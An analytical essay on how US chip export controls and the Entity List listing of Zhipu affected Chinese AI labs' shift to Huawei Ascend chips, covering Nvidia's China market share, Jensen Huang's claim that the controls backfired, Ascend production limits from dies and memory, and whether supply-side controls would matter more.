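By December 2026, DeepSeek had moved at least as far towards Huawei as Zhipu had. DeepSeek serves heavy traffic on Ascend chips and has rebuilt its basic software for them. Since Zhipu was put on the Entity List, it has disclosed only one training run on Ascend, which produced a fairly small image model. A lab evidently doesn't need to be listed to make this move, and Zhipu would probably have adopted more domestic chips even if it hadn't been listed.

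The listing could still have sped up the switch to Chinese chips. DeepSeek is only one company, and an unusually prominent one. An unlisted Zhipu might have felt less pressure from Beijing than DeepSeek did and bought H20s for longer.

The comparison is also valid only if the Entity List did not affect DeepSeek, which is doubtful. The US listed Zhipu only days before DeepSeek released R1. During 2025 American officials publicly accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused it of extracting capabilities from their models. DeepSeek could easily have concluded that it would be listed too and moved to Huawei as a precaution. If so, the list pushes labs towards domestic chips even before they are on it, and comparing listed labs with unlisted ones understates its total effect.

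Fear of a listing is a poor explanation for the January 2025 deployment, which Huawei rushed through to meet demand, and for the first training attempt, which the Financial Times traced to Chinese officials. It is a more plausible explanation for the software releases and the V5 plan, which came after Reuters revealed the committee's decision. But by then DeepSeek was also short of computing power and under pressure from Beijing, and either could explain the same conduct. Working openly with Huawei is also an odd way to avoid a listing, given the American warning in May 2025 about using Ascend chips. It makes more sense if DeepSeek thought a listing was inevitable or was not thinking much about one.

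Even if fear of being listed pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei, publishing the decision now would probably not push it much further. DeepSeek already lacks new H200s and easy access to rented computing abroad, so it would mainly lose ordinary American servers and parts, and any chance of a licence if Nvidia resumed H200 sales. The listing would affect its choice of chips more if both governments allowed H200s to be sold freely again.

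## Jensen Huang's claim that controls backfired, and the limits on Chinese chip output

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has been the best-known critic of American chip controls. In May 2025, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, he called them a failure that had helped China's own chip companies. If he is right, the controls have done damage well beyond Zhipu and DeepSeek. But Huawei can gain from a customer Nvidia loses only if Huawei has chips to sell, and its output has been limited.

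### Huang's case

Huang told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%, and that Chinese companies had taken the rest, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. He said AI research in China had continued anyway, because researchers who could not get enough Nvidia chips would "use the second best". He also said the controls had given local chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster.

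Huang described the long-term danger in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). As more chips of one make are used, more programmers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and increases sales. Huang said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. If they build on a Chinese platform instead of CUDA, he argued, that platform will improve and then spread to other countries. By this reasoning, each sale that Nvidia loses can bring Huawei both money and programmers.

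Huang said the H20 ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and a $5.5 billion write-off, and he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He may still be right, but the market shares are his own figures, and Nvidia's stake in China gave him a strong reason to stress the harm.

He was also talking about controls on whole countries, not the Entity List. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) connects the "failure" remark to the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and blocked China entirely. In the transcript, the remark comes at the end of a long complaint about the H20 restrictions. Listing Zhipu removed one customer that was small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, so Huang could be right about the country-wide controls even if the listing had almost no effect on Huawei.

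### Why Nvidia's share fell

Huang later said that Nvidia's 95% share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*, which attributes the loss to both American controls and Chinese bans. He repeated the figure in an interview described in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, adding that US policy had "largely backfired". In May 2026 he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

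New sales of Nvidia's main AI chips in China were roughly zero at some points, but not for any full year. Reuters reported in 2026 that the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025 at about 55%, or 2.2 million cards out of some 4 million. That year included several months of lawful H20 sales, and the figure counts weak and strong cards equally.

Nvidia's market share in China fell from 95% to 50% mostly while the US was banning one Nvidia chip after another and the Chinese government was putting only mild pressure on buyers. American rules are the most likely main cause, though Chinese chips were also improving. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China from May to July 2025. The American licence requirement is enough to explain that.

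Beijing's part is clearest in the following quarter. By then Washington was willing to license the H20, and Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Beijing's pressure on buyers probably accounts for most of the gap, but Nvidia also mentioned stronger Chinese competition, and Washington had not yet written its demand for a 15% cut of the sales into a regulation.

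Sales recovered briefly before the halt in November 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly a fifth of three months' spending in a $50 billion annual market. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), and his interim successor, Colette Kress, disclosed the halt five days later. She did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's next forecast excludes Chinese data-centre sales, but this is weak evidence about whether sales will resume, because its August forecast also excluded them for the quarter in which it sold the $2.4 billion.

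Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall each government caused. American rules had made the H20 a weak product, which made it easier for Beijing to turn away. Blackwell might have been much harder to refuse.

### What limits Ascend output

Each Ascend 910C needs two processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. It also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. A shortage of either dies or HBM delays production.

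SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces the dies with a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the best in Taiwan. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study from early 2025, put SMIC's output from this process at 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC had enough machines for printing circuits but was short of American tools for etching, coating and inspecting wafers. It then acquired some of these tools from other Chinese factories and aimed for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

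About 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer, and CSIS's sources said that only 20% of them, or 16, were fully functional. They disputed an earlier Financial Times report of 40%. Larger dies tend to have lower yields because each has more area in which a defect can fall. SMIC's yield on smaller phone processors was 50–70%.

Even at the lower yield, 50,000 wafers a month would give 800,000 good dies, enough for 400,000 910Cs. About a quarter of these would fail during packaging, when the dies and memory are joined, leaving 300,000 a month. SMIC would never give Ascend all its capacity, since Huawei also needs phone and network chips and SMIC has other customers. But a fifth of that capacity would still produce 720,000 910Cs a year.

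Huawei also had a stockpile of Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It had used shell companies to order them, in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the figure at 2.9 million. They expected Huawei to use up the stockpile by about the middle of 2026, but thought SMIC could make enough dies by then for Huawei to do without it.

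That left memory as the tightest constraint. By Patel and colleagues' count, China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the start of enforcement. After that, Huawei would depend largely on CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, which had shipped very little HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks per chip.

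### How many chips Huawei has made

Estimates of Ascend output vary severalfold, even for the same year. The table gives the main ones for 2025 and 2026, including plans that Bloomberg and Reuters attributed to Huawei. The July 2025 figure comes from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI.

| Date of estimate | Source | Year covered | Ascend chips |
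|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 at most |
| July 2025 | Blablová and Rahman, on Huawei's reported target | 2025 | 400,000 |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues, with no more foreign HBM | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 (910C) |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 2026 | 600,000 (910C) |
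| March 2026 | Reuters, on Huawei's plans | 2026 | 750,000 (950PR) |

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so the best check on the 2025 forecasts is IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped. That is very close to the SemiAnalysis forecast and four times Kessler's ceiling. Kessler's ceiling was far too low if he meant all Ascend chips, but he may have been counting only those that Chinese factories could make without the Taiwanese dies.

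The low forecast for 2026 looks doubtful too. It assumed that Huawei would depend on CXMT's memory, but Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 950 series would use HBM of its own design. DeepSeek was serving customers on 950 chips by 2026, so Huawei evidently got memory from somewhere. How much it got is still unclear, and a plan to ship 750,000 chips does not prove that it has enough memory to make them.

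The available figures for 2027 compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Huawei's output grows more slowly than Nvidia's.

### Ascend output in H100-equivalents

A count of chips doesn't account for how fast each one is. Chips can be converted to H100-equivalents by multiplying their number by their peak speed and dividing by the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Blablová and Rahman list peak speeds, for 16-bit numbers, of 752 trillion operations per second for the 910C, 376 trillion for the 910B and 989 trillion for the H100. SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 chips for 2025 consists of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 others, which can be treated as 910Bs.

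- 910C: 653,000 × 752 ÷ 989 ≈ 497,000
- 910B: 152,000 × 376 ÷ 989 ≈ 58,000

Huawei's total output for 2025 comes to about 555,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if most of the nearly 880,000 American chips licensed for China in 2026 were H200s, the approvals covered considerably more computing power than Huawei's 2025 output.

The conversion probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reportedly reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. At 60%, the 910Cs would be equivalent to 392,000 H100s instead of 497,000. The gap between the two chips is even wider in FP8, which roughly doubles an H100's speed but is not supported by the 910C.

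Peak speed also doesn't reflect how fast chips exchange data with each other. The 910C can exchange 540 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, compared with 900 for the H100. The 910C has more memory, 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and reads it at nearly the same rate. None of these figures reflects crashes or bugs, which developers often complain about in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.

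### If every chip already has a buyer

Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 chips a year and has customers for all of them. If the US lists a lab that had planned to buy 20,000 Nvidia chips, and the lab orders 20,000 Ascends instead, Huawei still makes 800,000 chips and its other Chinese customers get 20,000 fewer. Those that are not listed can apply for licensed Nvidia chips to fill the gap. The listing changes who owns which chips without increasing Huawei's sales.

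This seems close to conditions in 2026, when both Zhipu and DeepSeek were short of computing power. There was also little sign that Huawei had spare Ascends to export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use the chips, but her office withdrew the remark and Huawei said it had sold none there (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*).

Still, a new customer can raise output indirectly if it bids up the price of Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend because phone chips were more profitable. Higher Ascend prices could persuade SMIC to shift capacity, but extra dies are useless without memory. Higher revenue could also pay for new factories, though the sums are modest. At about $16,000 each, 20,000 910B chips would bring in $320 million, while Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking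 equipment in 2024, before Zhipu was put on the Entity List.

The stronger reply to the reallocation argument is that better software makes existing chips more useful. If a lab finds a way to run models 10% faster on Ascend and publishes the code, everyone with those chips benefits. Across 805,000 chips, that would be equivalent to adding about 80,000, without SMIC making any more. There was a lot of room for such improvement in early 2025. CSIS cited a Chinese magazine's finding that Ascends were the AI chips most likely to be underused in China, because officials pressed organisations to buy them but few models ran on them.

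CSIS also singled out DeepSeek as a lab that could change this, since its engineers had already programmed Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA. DeepSeek had reportedly judged CANN to be years away from being a viable alternative. Google's move from Nvidia's chips to its own, a comparable change of software, took two to three years to produce benefits. DeepSeek's release of Ascend tools in September 2026 fits Huang's argument, because a leading lab improved a rival platform for everyone, but DeepSeek was not on the Entity List when it did so.

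Similarly, higher production should improve SMIC's yield, because its engineers learn from every wafer. But if Ascend's share of the production line is already full, another customer for Ascend chips doesn't lead to more wafers, so it doesn't add to what the engineers learn.

The reallocation argument would be much weaker if the chip shortage eased, which may happen. Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. They also thought that CXMT could eventually make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its capacity. McGuire's forecast doesn't rule out an end to the shortage, because Huawei could meet Chinese demand while remaining far behind Nvidia worldwide. Once Huawei had chips left over, a lab that could not buy from Nvidia would be a valuable customer.

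### Restricting chipmakers instead

Restricting the supply of domestic chips, for example by listing the memory maker CXMT, could have a much larger effect than changing the demand for them by listing a lab. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies, instead of about 300,000. Even if the lower figure proves too low, no single lab's orders could make a comparable difference. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, eight months after Zhipu was added, and SemiAnalysis urged the administration to restrict it.

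Huawei's history supports the distinction. In 2020 it had a 7-nanometre AI chip ready for TSMC to make, and Beijing was telling government agencies to replace foreign technology. Washington then tightened Huawei's Entity List restrictions, which cut the company off from TSMC and delayed the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei could not fill its orders, and CSIS concluded that Nvidia had gained the business.

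Supply controls have gaps, however. When Washington announces a rule in advance, suppliers can rush shipments before it takes effect, as Samsung did with memory before the December 2024 deadline. Rules aimed at particular companies are also weak because other companies can resell to them. SMIC acquired American tools from sellers that included SiEn and Pensun, which had been able to buy them by promising to make only less advanced chips. A ban on selling the same tools to anyone in China would have closed that route.

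Huang's objection also applies to these controls, because they give China a reason to develop its own tools and memory. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign equipment, has raised $2.8 billion. But someone can oppose the chip controls and still favour restricting tools. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, agreed with him that Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China, and called it "precisely backwards" to limit chips while letting China buy the machines that make them.
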